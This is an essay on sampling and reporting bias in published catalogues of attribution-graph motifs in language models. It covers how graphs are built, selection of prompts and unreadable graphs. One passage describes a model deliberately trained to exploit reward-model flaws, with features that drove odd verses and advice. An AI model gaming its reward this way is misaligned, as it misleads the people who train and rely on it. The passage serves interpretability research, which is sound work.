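# Prompt sampling and reporting bias in catalogues of attribution-graph motifs

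## Attribution graphs, motifs and the claim that a motif is common

An attribution graph is a partial map of the steps a language model takes on one prompt. Its nodes are mainly features, which are sparsely active units, learned by an auxiliary model, that often stand for a concept people can name. Its edges are the direct effects of those features on each other and on the output. Two companion papers from the AI company Anthropic set out the technique in its present form in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

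People who read many of these graphs notice patterns that seem to recur, such as two routes from the same input to the same answer, or information stored on a full stop. A motif is a pattern of this kind that has been reported in the graphs of several different prompts. A catalogue is any published list or collection of motifs, with the graphs offered as their instances. How people chose the prompts determines whether a catalogue supports the conclusion, which readers will easily draw, that the model uses these motifs on much of the text it processes.

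### How a graph is made

In the standard example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. We cannot tell from the output alone whether the model does the same or memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

Most language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of component. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position with large banks of neurons. These neurons are hard to interpret individually because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLPs with features. Their largest one for Claude 3.5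 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). A replacement model is the original model with these features in place of the MLP neurons.

The replacement model copies the original imperfectly. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement model gave the same next token as the original on half of a varied sample of prompts. So for each prompt the method adds error nodes, which make up the difference between the features' output and the original model's activity. Nobody can interpret an error node, but its size gives some idea of how much the features fail to capture.

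The method also freezes attention. It takes the attention patterns from the original model's run on the Dallas prompt and holds them fixed, together with the model's normalisation factors. The direct effect of one feature on another then becomes linear, and the weight of an edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has a simple definition:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activity of the source on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the sum over all linear paths from the source to the target. With invented numbers, if a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, the edge is 2. The total input to the "Texas" feature is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature becomes active if this input passes a threshold.

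Because attention is frozen, a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why the attention layers moved it there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap by explaining attention patterns through features and adding the result to the graphs. Neuronpedia now offers graphs with attention nodes for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. Whether to use features rather than neurons is also an open question again. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The motifs that Lindsey and colleagues list, however, come from graphs with learned features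 and frozen attention.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm estimates how much each node influences the output through all paths and keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of that influence. It then prunes the edges in a similar way. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, and changing them can change how much of the graph a reader sees. One prompt about an acronym gave 137 nodes at a threshold of 0.9 and 55 at the default of 0.8.

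The remaining graph is still too large to take in, so an annotator uses judgement to simplify it. The annotator looks at the texts that activate each feature, labels it, and groups features that play the same role in the graph into a supernode. For example, one feature in the "Texas" supernode responds to law and government in Texas, but the annotator treats it as simply "Texas" because law is irrelevant to the Dallas prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave the task to a language model, whose supernodes scored about as well as human ones on automated tests of interpretability.

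For the Dallas prompt, the finished diagram has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin" and another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". It also has direct edges from "Dallas" to the answer, which form a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

All this describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Part of the agreement in such tests is guaranteed, because the technique fixes activity up to a chosen layer, which makes direct effects before that layer match the graph. The change in the output is better evidence, and it is hard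 to explain unless a step for the state contributes to the answer.

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from five organisations, reports the same two steps and the same kind of shortcut in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It also describes the graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. The Dallas graph shows how a model got to Austin on one occasion, but does not directly show how the model stores facts about capitals. Any general claim about a model's behaviour has to come from comparing graphs.

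### The motifs that researchers report

The word "motif" came into this field from biology. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used it for abstract patterns they had seen "over and over" in image-recognition networks, without setting a numerical threshold. In network science, a motif must occur significantly more often in the observed network than in comparable randomised ones, as Stone, Simberloff and Artzy-Randrup (2019) explain in *Network motifs and their origins*. The researcher counts the pattern, shuffles the connections many times while keeping each node's number of connections the same, and calculates how many standard deviations the real count lies above the shuffled average. Researchers usually consider a pattern over-represented if the result is above 1.96.

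Lindsey and colleagues use the looser sense. They describe ten patterns under the heading "Commonly Observed Circuit Components and Structure" and indicate in a word or phrase how often each one occurs.

| Motif | Description | Wording on frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Input, abstract and output features | Paths start at features for the words of the prompt, pass through more abstract ones and end at features that promote particular tokens | "in most prompts" |
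| Convergent paths and shortcuts | One node affects another by several routes, often of different lengths | "often" |
| Smeared features | The same feature is active at many neighbouring positions, with similar edges at each | "in many cases" |
| Long-range connections | An edge skips layers, in extreme cases from the first layer to the output | "sometimes" |
| Special tokens | Line breaks, full stops and other punctuation hold important information | "in several instances" |
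| Default circuits | A pathway, such as one for "can't answer the question", is active unless something suppresses it | "several instances" |
| Early attention | Earlier positions in the prompt have nodes only in the earlier layers | "often (though not always)" |
| Multifaceted features | A feature stands for a combination of concepts, and a given prompt may need only one of them | "often" |
| Confidence reduction | A late feature lowers the probability of the very token that is likely to come next | "often" |
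| "Boring" circuits | Features register something obvious, for instance that the prompt is about numbers | "usually" |

Lindsey and colleagues say their list of motifs came from "studying many attribution graphs", but they do not state how many graphs they studied or how many contained each motif. "Several instances" could mean three graphs out of ten or three out of a thousand. Their strongest statement about frequency comes elsewhere in the paper, where they call parallel mechanisms "the rule, not the exception" and report finding them on almost every prompt they investigate. That statement, too, is based only on the prompts they investigated.

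Some entries may also be frequent partly because of the tool. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to every later layer, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this makes long-range edges much more prominent. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks about Copenhagen. A transcoder trained layer by layer produced a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features of the first layer. The two graphs would give different counts of long-range connections for the same model and prompt.

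They compare convergent paths to the "coherent feedforward loop", a well-known motif in biological networks, but report no test against randomised graphs. Such a test would be useful because it would show whether the loop is more frequent than random wiring would produce, though it would not measure the share of prompts on which the model uses the loop.

### Existence, recurrence and prevalence

The sentence "Claude 3.5 Haiku has default circuits" can express three different claims. It can mean that the model uses a default circuit on at least one prompt, or that default circuits recur in the graphs a team has examined. It can also be a claim about prevalence, that the model uses a default circuit on a certain share of the prompts in a stated population, such as the questions users asked it last month. Because the same sentence can express all three, a researcher can easily move from one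 to the next without noticing.

One prompt is enough to show that a mechanism exists, if it is examined well. A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so it should be backed by an intervention that changes the output as the graph predicts, as in the swap of Texas for California. Comparing it with an alternative explanation also helps. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods, including causal analyses, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A prompt picked out of thousands because it looked promising can still prove that a mechanism exists, provided the follow-up test is sound.

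To show that a motif recurs, a team needs a list of the graphs it examined, a record of which ones contain the motif, and a rule for deciding what counts as a match. The rule has to be looser than "the same features", because Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. The graphs don't have to be a random sample if the team limits its claim to the graphs on the list. A hypothetical report that "we found it in 14 of the 40 graphs we read" would be true and useful however the team chose the 40.

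Estimating how common a motif is takes much more than finding examples of it. Researchers have to define a population of prompts, sample from it by a procedure that ignores the result, decide whether the motif is present for each prompt, and report the uncertainty of the estimate. Méloux and colleagues similarly argue that researchers across interpretability should treat findings as statistical estimates and quantify their uncertainty.

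Cognitive scientists have worked on a version of this problem. In *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022) complain that colleagues often dismiss detailed experiments on a few people as case studies. They propose testing for the effect separately in each participant, with a known false positive rate, and then estimating the proportion of the population that would show it. They note that the approach also applies to neural networks and to sampled units such as neurons. A prompt can also serve as the unit.

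The samples need not be huge, which is encouraging for a field in which each case takes hours. Ince and colleagues calculate that an effect in 4 of 5 participants supports a prevalence of at least about 25%, and so does an effect in 6 of 10, 10 of 20 or 22 of 50. But the calculation assumes a random sample and a test with a controlled false-positive rate. When a person looks for a default circuit in a graph, that rate is not yet controlled, so a research team would first have to measure how often annotators see the motif where it is absent. Ince and colleagues also state that their method cannot be used on a single participant, so it cannot be used on a single striking graph either.

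Work on attention heads, the units that make up attention layers, shows that a behaviour can recur often in one dataset without being common in general. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe an earlier study that found a head that continues ordered sequences on a purpose-built dataset. On more general text, the same head also copied, compared and produced acronyms. They conclude that a head's behaviour on the full range of text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". A researcher who had seen only the purpose-built dataset could have reported hundreds of consistent cases, all real, and still been wrong about what the head usually does.

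### Two meanings of "arbitrary prompt"

Ameisen and colleagues write that pruning lets them produce sparse, interpretable graphs "for arbitrary prompts". Earlier techniques often began with a task and a set of prompts built around it, but this method can produce a graph for any text. In the abstract, they write of "prompts of interest" because they ran the method on prompts that interested them.

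"Arbitrary" can mean that something works on any prompt, but in a statistical context readers can easily take it to mean that the prompts were drawn without regard to the result. The first meaning does not imply the second. A thermometer works on anybody, yet the temperatures recorded in a hospital ward are a poor guide to those of the town. One case study in *Circuit Tracing* examines the model's ability to form acronyms for arbitrary titles, using a fictional body called the National Digital Analytics Group. The researchers invented the name, which is a good way to rule out memorisation but is unrelated to how prompts are sampled.

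The paper does use randomly sampled prompts to measure how well the replacement model works. But when measuring how often the replacement and original models agree on the next token, Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicts correctly with a confidence below 80%, to exclude "boring" ones. This filter is reasonable for comparing replacement models, but a motif's share among these tokens could differ from its share in all text, most obviously if the motif occurs mainly in easy predictions.

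Even in a large collection of graphs, a motif that appears often isn't necessarily common across prompts in general. People had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the 2025 review, but they chose their own prompts, and many presumably tried variations on examples they had read about.

### Where a prompt can drop out

The graph for a prompt appears in a catalogue only if somebody chooses the prompt, traces it, reads the graph, judges the result interesting, and publishes it.

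Each graph works backwards from one output token, so the researcher has to choose a token as well as a prompt. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to have certain odd habits. In one transcript, it listed some law schools and then urged the user to call the emergency services. The researchers traced the first word after the list, where the topic begins to change. That was the right place to look for the odd habit, and a graph for a word in the middle of the list might well not have shown it. An estimate of prevalence therefore has to fix the rule for choosing tokens as well as the rule for choosing prompts.

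Tracing a graph takes little effort once a trained replacement model and computing power are in place, so the bottleneck is reading the graphs. Patel and colleagues estimate that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours, so a thousand graphs would take one person between half a year and a year of full-time work. Many graphs also remain unclear however long somebody studies them. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers then judge which graphs are interesting and choose which to publish, and a paper has room for only a few.

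Patel and colleagues describe unusually clearly how they selected their examples. They collected 1,000 snippets of one or two sentences from Wikipedia, filtering against stop words and highly predictable next tokens, and traced them all in Gemma-2-2B. One language model grouped the features, and another rated how interesting each graph was. The researchers used the ratings to narrow the 1,000 graphs to ten, examined those ten and presented two. In one, the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" leads to "Fork", and features for rivers are active although the text mentions no water. Patel and colleagues interpret this as planning ahead, since the model tends to continue with "Fork of the Flathead River".

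The one published graph with apparent planning makes up half of the published pair and a thousandth of the graphs traced. Neither fraction estimates how common planning is, because the rating was for interest and no person checked the other 990 graphs for planning. The filtering suits the purpose Patel and colleagues give for the exercise, which is to find graphs worth a look.

A prompt's chance of entering a catalogue is the product of its chances of passing each of the five stages. If prompts with a given motif are more likely to pass any one stage, and the other stages do not cancel the advantage, the motif will make up a larger share of the catalogue than of the population. Reading and judging are the obvious stages for this, since a recognisable motif makes a graph easier to understand and more worth showing.

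Selection also happens within the graphs. For the interactive versions that accompany their paper, Lindsey and colleagues added an extra round of pruning, having first tagged some key nodes to protect them from removal. Motif counts from the published graphs therefore leave out some of what the authors considered less important.

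## What authors say about how they chose their examples

Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say this figure is hard to quantify precisely. They describe their published cases as successes in which they learned something interesting, and call them "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". They suspect that similar mechanisms operate on other prompts but say they cannot guarantee it.

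These admissions are credible because authors gain little by understating how general their results are. The remark about tools explains only part of the selection, though. Lindsey and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that they focused largely on "interesting" circuits, so their interests also affected which examples they chose.

The researchers also labelled the features and formed the supernodes before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they could not keep regrouping features to get the result they wanted. They tried to choose each case study before running its validation experiments. This matters because a team that ran interventions on a hundred prompts and published the ten that worked would probably include a few that worked by luck. These precautions make the test of each example more reliable, but they don't affect which prompts the researchers tried.

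Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed in advance, but they call this judgment subjective. They note that they did not formally pre-register their hypotheses (record them with a timestamp before seeing the results) or make a blinded comparison.

### What "about a quarter" leaves out

The paper does not give the number of prompts behind its success rate of one quarter. If the team had drawn its prompts at random, 10 successes in 40 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 40% for the true success rate, while 250 successes in 1,000 would give one of about 22% to 28%.

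Lindsey and colleagues also do not say where the prompts came from, so even a precise success rate would be hard to apply to other text. Experts may learn which prompts trace well and favour them, which would raise their success rate above that for ordinary text, or they may seek out difficult behaviour, which would lower it. It is unclear whether ten variations on one prompt count as one attempt or ten, and how much insight an annotator needs before calling it satisfying.

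Lindsey and colleagues also do not list the prompts on which the method failed, though they describe the kinds of case in which it fails. Outsiders therefore cannot trace those prompts again with better tools or check whether they have something in common.

Elsewhere, the same paper reports a frequency in much more detail, though for a feature rather than a motif. The model with odd habits had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represents these flaws and tested it on 100 short questions and statements laid out as a dialogue with an assistant. The feature was active in all 100, but in only one, a request for a poem, when they removed the dialogue format. Five related features were active in between 19% and 100% of the dialogues, and in at most 3% of the texts without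 the format.

For this claim, the paper gives the number of prompts, their format and the rule for counting, so the scope is clear, even though short questions are only one kind of conversation. The paper probably gives a denominator for the feature but not for the motifs because a computer can instantly check whether a feature is active, whereas somebody has to read and interpret a graph to find a motif.

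### The open collections

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library that produces attribution graphs for openly available models. Its demonstration for Gemma-2-2B includes 15 human-annotated graphs that anyone can inspect, and Patel and colleagues list the prompts.

| Subject | Number of prompts | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence grammar | 4 | "The keys on the cabinet", continued with "are" |
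| Analogies | 3 | "Mexico:peso :: Europe:", continued with "euro" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | 3 | The same fact in English, French and Spanish |
| The season after spring | 2 | The same fact in French and Spanish |
| Addition | 2 | "2 + 1 =" and "3 + 5 =" |
| Acronyms | 1 | "The International Advanced Security Group (IAS", continued with "G" |

All 15 prompts are short, and nearly all have one obvious continuation. None contains a conversation, computer code or a long document. Several are also very similar to one another. The three Michael Jordan prompts are useful for comparing languages, but because of them a motif count could include the same pathway to basketball three times.

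The set also seems to reflect its makers' interests. One example, "The guitarist knew the song", can end there or continue with "is", and Michael Hanna, one of the library's two lead authors, had already studied how language models handle ambiguous fragments of this kind. Choosing examples this way is fine for a demonstration, but it becomes a limitation when other researchers who need human-annotated graphs use the same 15. Patel and colleagues did so when they compared machine-made supernodes with human ones, and they list the small range of tasks among their study's limitations.

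Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring how language models work inside, has a far larger collection. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) reported on 13 June that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs. The 2025 review's total of more than 7,000 dates from August, according to Neuronpedia. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced new types of graph in April but did not update that figure. The tools came out in May 2025, so most of those 7,000 graphs date from the first few weeks, when many users were presumably just trying out the tools.

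Several things steer users towards certain prompts. When Anthropic released the tools, it invited people to help find more interesting circuits. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* page opens on the Dallas prompt, and its menu offers graphs marked "Featured" and "Mine". Lin explains that the site features graphs from the *circuit-tracer* library and Anthropic's paper by default, and that other people can ask for theirs to be added. Someone browsing the menu therefore sees only part of a collection that was already limited to prompts users thought worth entering.

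A larger collection of user-generated graphs only shows more precisely what users like to try. The total may also include many near-duplicates, since a user can trace one prompt repeatedly with different pruning settings.

The choice of prompts will matter more as counting motifs gets easier. Lin and colleagues describe a tool by Michael Kenney that runs network-motif analysis on any graph in Neuronpedia's format. With it, a researcher could easily tabulate motif frequencies for hundreds of user-made graphs. The table might be accurate for those graphs but a poor guide to the model's behaviour on other text.

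### Why familiar prompts keep coming back

Follow-up research tends to reuse the same few examples. Hanna and colleagues present two case studies, the Dallas prompt and the Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan, and both reproduce known results. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) used five prompts, including what he calls classic "capitals" circuits, to test a way of grouping features. Patel and colleagues built a set of 100 questions about capitals, and Lin and colleagues illustrate their new attention nodes with the Dallas graph. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced how GPT-2, an older model, completes a range of years with a later year. They chose this task because earlier work had characterised its circuit.

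Reusing a familiar prompt makes sense, because researchers want to test a new method on something whose structure they already know. But a reader who counts the publications that report an intermediate step between a question and its answer will count the Dallas prompt several times, and may mistake repeated study of one prompt for evidence that the motif is widespread.

Biologists have measured a similar effect in databases of protein interactions, where heavily studied proteins appear better connected than others. Some of the difference may be real, since researchers have reason to study proteins that interact with many others. But a protein examined by hundreds of laboratories has also had more chances to have its interactions recorded. When researchers screen large numbers of proteins uniformly, they find connections spread more evenly. A database can therefore misrepresent which proteins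 have the most interactions even if every recorded interaction is real, and a catalogue of motifs could mislead in the same way even if every graph in it is correct.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research (2025)* mentions a comparable problem in cognitive science, where English speakers from Western, industrialised countries have long been over-represented among participants. The paper mainly discusses what researchers can infer about unexamined language models from a mechanism found in one model. The same question arises within a single model when researchers generalise from the prompts they traced to prompts they did not trace.

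### The case for choosing examples by hand

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs", and selecting examples does little harm for that purpose. In their study of rhyming poetry, for example, they expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Instead they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break before the second line. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, but a single well-tested case is enough to refute the claim that the model never plans a rhyme. It also helps that the result went against their expectation.

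Rare mechanisms can be worth finding, too. If a model has a pathway that serves a hidden goal, its developers would want to know about it even if it affects only one answer in ten thousand. A random sample of a few hundred prompts would probably miss it, but a researcher who looks where they suspect a problem has a much better chance of finding it.

They also argue that a young science has to begin with description. They compare their tools to a microscope and say that the best measure of an instrument's value is the discoveries it enables. In the 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues add the example of naturalists who catalogued the variation in finches' beaks before the theory of evolution explained it. The argument is persuasive for motifs, because nobody could have written a rule for counting default circuits before noticing one, and a survey designed too early might have counted the wrong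 things.

A random sample would also have been a slow way to start. If the one-in-four success rate held for random prompts, reading 100 graphs at one to two hours each would take 100 to 200 hours and yield about 25 satisfying ones, many of them perhaps about something obvious. A team that wants to learn what a new tool can reveal has reason to choose prompts that look promising.

Most importantly, researchers tested individual cases with interventions, and the effects were large enough that the explanations are hard to dismiss as something read into a diagram. In the study of the model that exploits reward models, the model had a habit of adding a verse about the poem it had just written. When the researchers suppressed the features for the supposed flaws, the probability of such a verse fell from about 48% to about 12%. In the transcript about law schools, 42% of 50 continuations mentioned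 calling the emergency services and 56% encouraged the user to vote. With the features suppressed, these figures were 6% and 0%.

Hanna and colleagues found that swapping Texas for California also works in Gemma-2-2B. With a reworded prompt, the model answered "Austin" with a probability of 44%. After they suppressed the "Texas" features and strengthened the "California" ones, "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%.

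Lindsey and colleagues also published some results that fit their account less well. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", as its training had encouraged. In the graph, the features for reward-model flaws contributed only weakly, and several unrelated pathways contributed more.

### The cherry-picking objection

Critics complained about cherry-picked results in interpretability before attribution graphs took their present form. They accept that good examples help readers build intuition, but they worry about papers that rest their argument on a series of striking examples. A large network contains so many possible sub-networks that anyone who searches long enough will find a few that seem to make sense. Statisticians can correct for the number of hypotheses a researcher has tried, but only if someone recorded that number. Selection can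 also distort progress, because a field that judges methods by their best results may favour ones that do badly on typical cases.

*Unboxing the Black Box (2025)*, a survey of the field, warns that the narrow scope of much of this research may lead to "cherry-picked" achievements. It argues that such results are not enough to show that researchers understand a neuron, particularly while the field lacks a common way to evaluate interpretations. This objection is sound, because understanding a neuron means knowing what it does across many contexts, and a few chosen ones cannot establish that. But a claim that a neuron contributed to one particular answer needs much less support.

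Readers usually cannot tell from published examples whether they were cherry-picked. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations (2026)* examines explanations that identify changes to an input that would have altered a model's decision. It finds that cherry-picking can be indistinguishable from ordinary variation even under strong assumptions about transparency. Reproducing a stated procedure does not prove that the researchers followed it, or that they reported every alternative they considered. The paper therefore calls for constraints that apply before anyone generates an explanation. The analogy with attribution graphs is imperfect, because the paper concerns explanations that may hide important aspects of a model's behaviour, whereas Lindsey and colleagues openly say that they selected their cases. Still, although anyone can regenerate the Dallas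 graph in an open model, doing so reveals nothing about the graphs that researchers set aside.

*Position (2026)* argues that description is not enough, even for now. It says that most work on the mechanisms of neural networks is still descriptive and that most circuit studies look at only one model, and it calls for research into how structures arise during training. Its cautionary example is neurons that respond to one class of image. These neurons exist and once looked like a promising route to understanding networks, but they turned out to be a side effect of training and explained less than researchers had thought.

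In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the most recent review of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that standards are still evolving and point to recent calls for claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. Lindsey and colleagues' case studies meet these criteria fairly well. If swapping Texas for California had left the answer unchanged, that would have counted against the proposed mechanism, and other researchers have repeated the experiment. Their statements about frequency meet the criteria much less well. A hundred new graphs without a default circuit would not contradict the statement that there are "several instances" of one, and nobody outside the team can repeat the calculation behind "about a quarter".

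The defence therefore works for claims that a mechanism exists, but leaves open how common it is. The 2025 review counts ten investigations in Lindsey and colleagues' paper. Even if every mechanism in them is exactly as described, each might operate on nearly all prompts or on one in a million, because the interventions would have given the same results in either case. Further tests on the same ten examples could make us more confident in the mechanisms without narrowing that range.

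The examples could also understate how common a mechanism is. Lindsey and colleagues point out that two different features may serve the same function on different prompts, so the amount of generalisation they identify is only a lower bound. Even their successful graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does, and the model can use a motif that the graph doesn't show.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is mostly careful in describing how its examples were chosen, but its introduction says that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps" before it answers. That may well be true, though selected success cases cannot establish how often the model does this.

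## Which graphs cannot be read, and what that hides

A graph is readable if an annotator can extract a satisfactory account of the computation from it. Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that only about a quarter of their prompts gave readable graphs. The known causes of failure depend on what the model is doing. Repeating a name, overriding a default and handling garbled spelling all make graphs harder to read, for different reasons, so the motifs involved in them are missing from the readable graphs more often than others. If failures were random, the motif frequencies among the readable graphs would still be about right.

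### When attention does the work

Ameisen and colleagues give an example of what freezing attention hides. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features on the first mention of the name to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the answer itself. This shows that the model said "Sally" because the name occurred earlier, but not how it picked that word out of the earlier ones. Research on very small models had already answered this question by identifying induction heads, which are attention heads that attend to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current word. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards here.

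The gap matters more when nobody knows the mechanism in advance. In another example, the user asks when the Second World War ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and the model answers B. The graph links this answer to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)", but omits the step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers had to search by hand for three features that respond to correct answers in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

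Both graphs look tidy, so an annotator could file them under simple copying. Catalogues then miss the motifs in which the model selects something from its context, such as a name to repeat or an option to choose. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that attention is central on a wide variety of prompts, though they don't estimate how many, and they chose case studies in which it mattered less. That was a sensible way to present a new method, but language models routinely look things up in the preceding text.

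### Where the features run out

Error nodes influence other nodes but have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a harmful request, disguised with scrambled spelling, that the model refused. Features for refusal were active just before the reply, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace the refusal to anything in the request.

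They did not find this surprising, because the text was so unlike what the transcoder usually processes. Their transcoders are also too small to have a feature for every concept the model may represent, so graphs for prompts on obscure subjects are probably hard to read as well. More generally, the 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, which covers several small open models, reports that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

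Errors also fall unevenly within a graph. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. When each layer had the same number of active features, the transcoder failed to explain about 5% to 12% of the variance in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last layer. Lindsey and colleagues typically find abstract features in the middle layers. If other models have a similar pattern of errors, annotators will recognise the input words and the output answer more easily than the steps between them. Multi-step motifs would then look rarer than they are, and direct shortcuts from input to output would look more common by comparison.

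### Features that stay inactive

By default, a graph contains only the features that are active on the prompt, but a feature can also matter because something has switched it off. For example, the model's "can't answer the question" features are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, the graph omits both the suppressed features and the suppression. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examining features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair.

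Default circuits are hard to count because a reader of ordinary graphs would notice the default pathway when the model declines to answer, but would tend to miss it when a familiar name has overridden it. If users mostly ask questions the model can answer, the reader would miss most instances. The number of default circuits in a catalogue therefore depends partly on how often researchers wrote a contrasting prompt.

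Writing a contrasting prompt requires guessing what the model might have done instead, but much of the appeal of attribution graphs is that people can explore them without a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues suggest disabling active features to see which inactive ones turn on. They also explain why studying a model's connections across all prompts at once may not help. Many connections between features have no effect in practice. An obvious way to filter them out is to keep only pairs of features that are often active together, but this would discard important cases of inhibition, because a feature that reliably silences another is hardly ever active alongside it. The 2025 review still lists identifying important suppressive edges as an open question.

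### One concept spread over many features

The twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" share no single feature. Researchers call this feature splitting. Each feature may well represent something real, such as one kind of context in which "during" is the natural next word, but it is narrower than the concept an annotator has in mind. Features also become less general as the transcoder gets larger, so training a bigger one to reduce the error nodes may make it harder to match features between prompts.

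Feature splitting does little harm when reading a single graph, because the annotator can merge the related features into a supernode. But it makes graphs harder to compare. A program that looks for the same features in each graph would miss the step that the twelve "during" prompts share, while a person who merges features by meaning will get a count that depends on how broadly they merge.

Splitting might also create motifs. The 2025 review describes models that look for a rhyme for "bent" and seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. The review does not settle whether the model uses several rough rules at once or the transcoder has broken one rule into pieces. An annotator would probably record these features as parallel paths, so Lindsey and colleagues' statement that parallel mechanisms are the norm could partly result from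 splitting.

Addition raises a similar doubt. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show "lookup table" features for particular combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues say in the review that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape. A catalogue based on such graphs could contain many lookup tables and no helix, even if the helix is the better description of the model.

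### Completeness, replacement and pruning

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features rather than error nodes. For the completeness score, they calculate the share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt words, then average these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. For the replacement score, they trace every path from the output back to either a prompt word or an error node, then calculate the share of total path strength that ends at prompt words.

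Suppose every node gets 90% of its input from features or words and 10% from error nodes. The completeness score is 0.9 however long the paths are. If there is one intermediate feature between the prompt and the answer, the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With four in a row, it is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A researcher who discarded graphs with low replacement scores would therefore tend to lose long chains of reasoning first.

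Published figures fit this pattern. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the small research model completes with "telephone", a cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Per-layer transcoders also produce longer paths. On another prompt that Ameisen and colleagues compared, paths averaged 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

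Pruning lowers both scores, because the calculation treats the removed nodes as errors. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt about an acronym at four thresholds:

| Pruning threshold | Completeness score | Number of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

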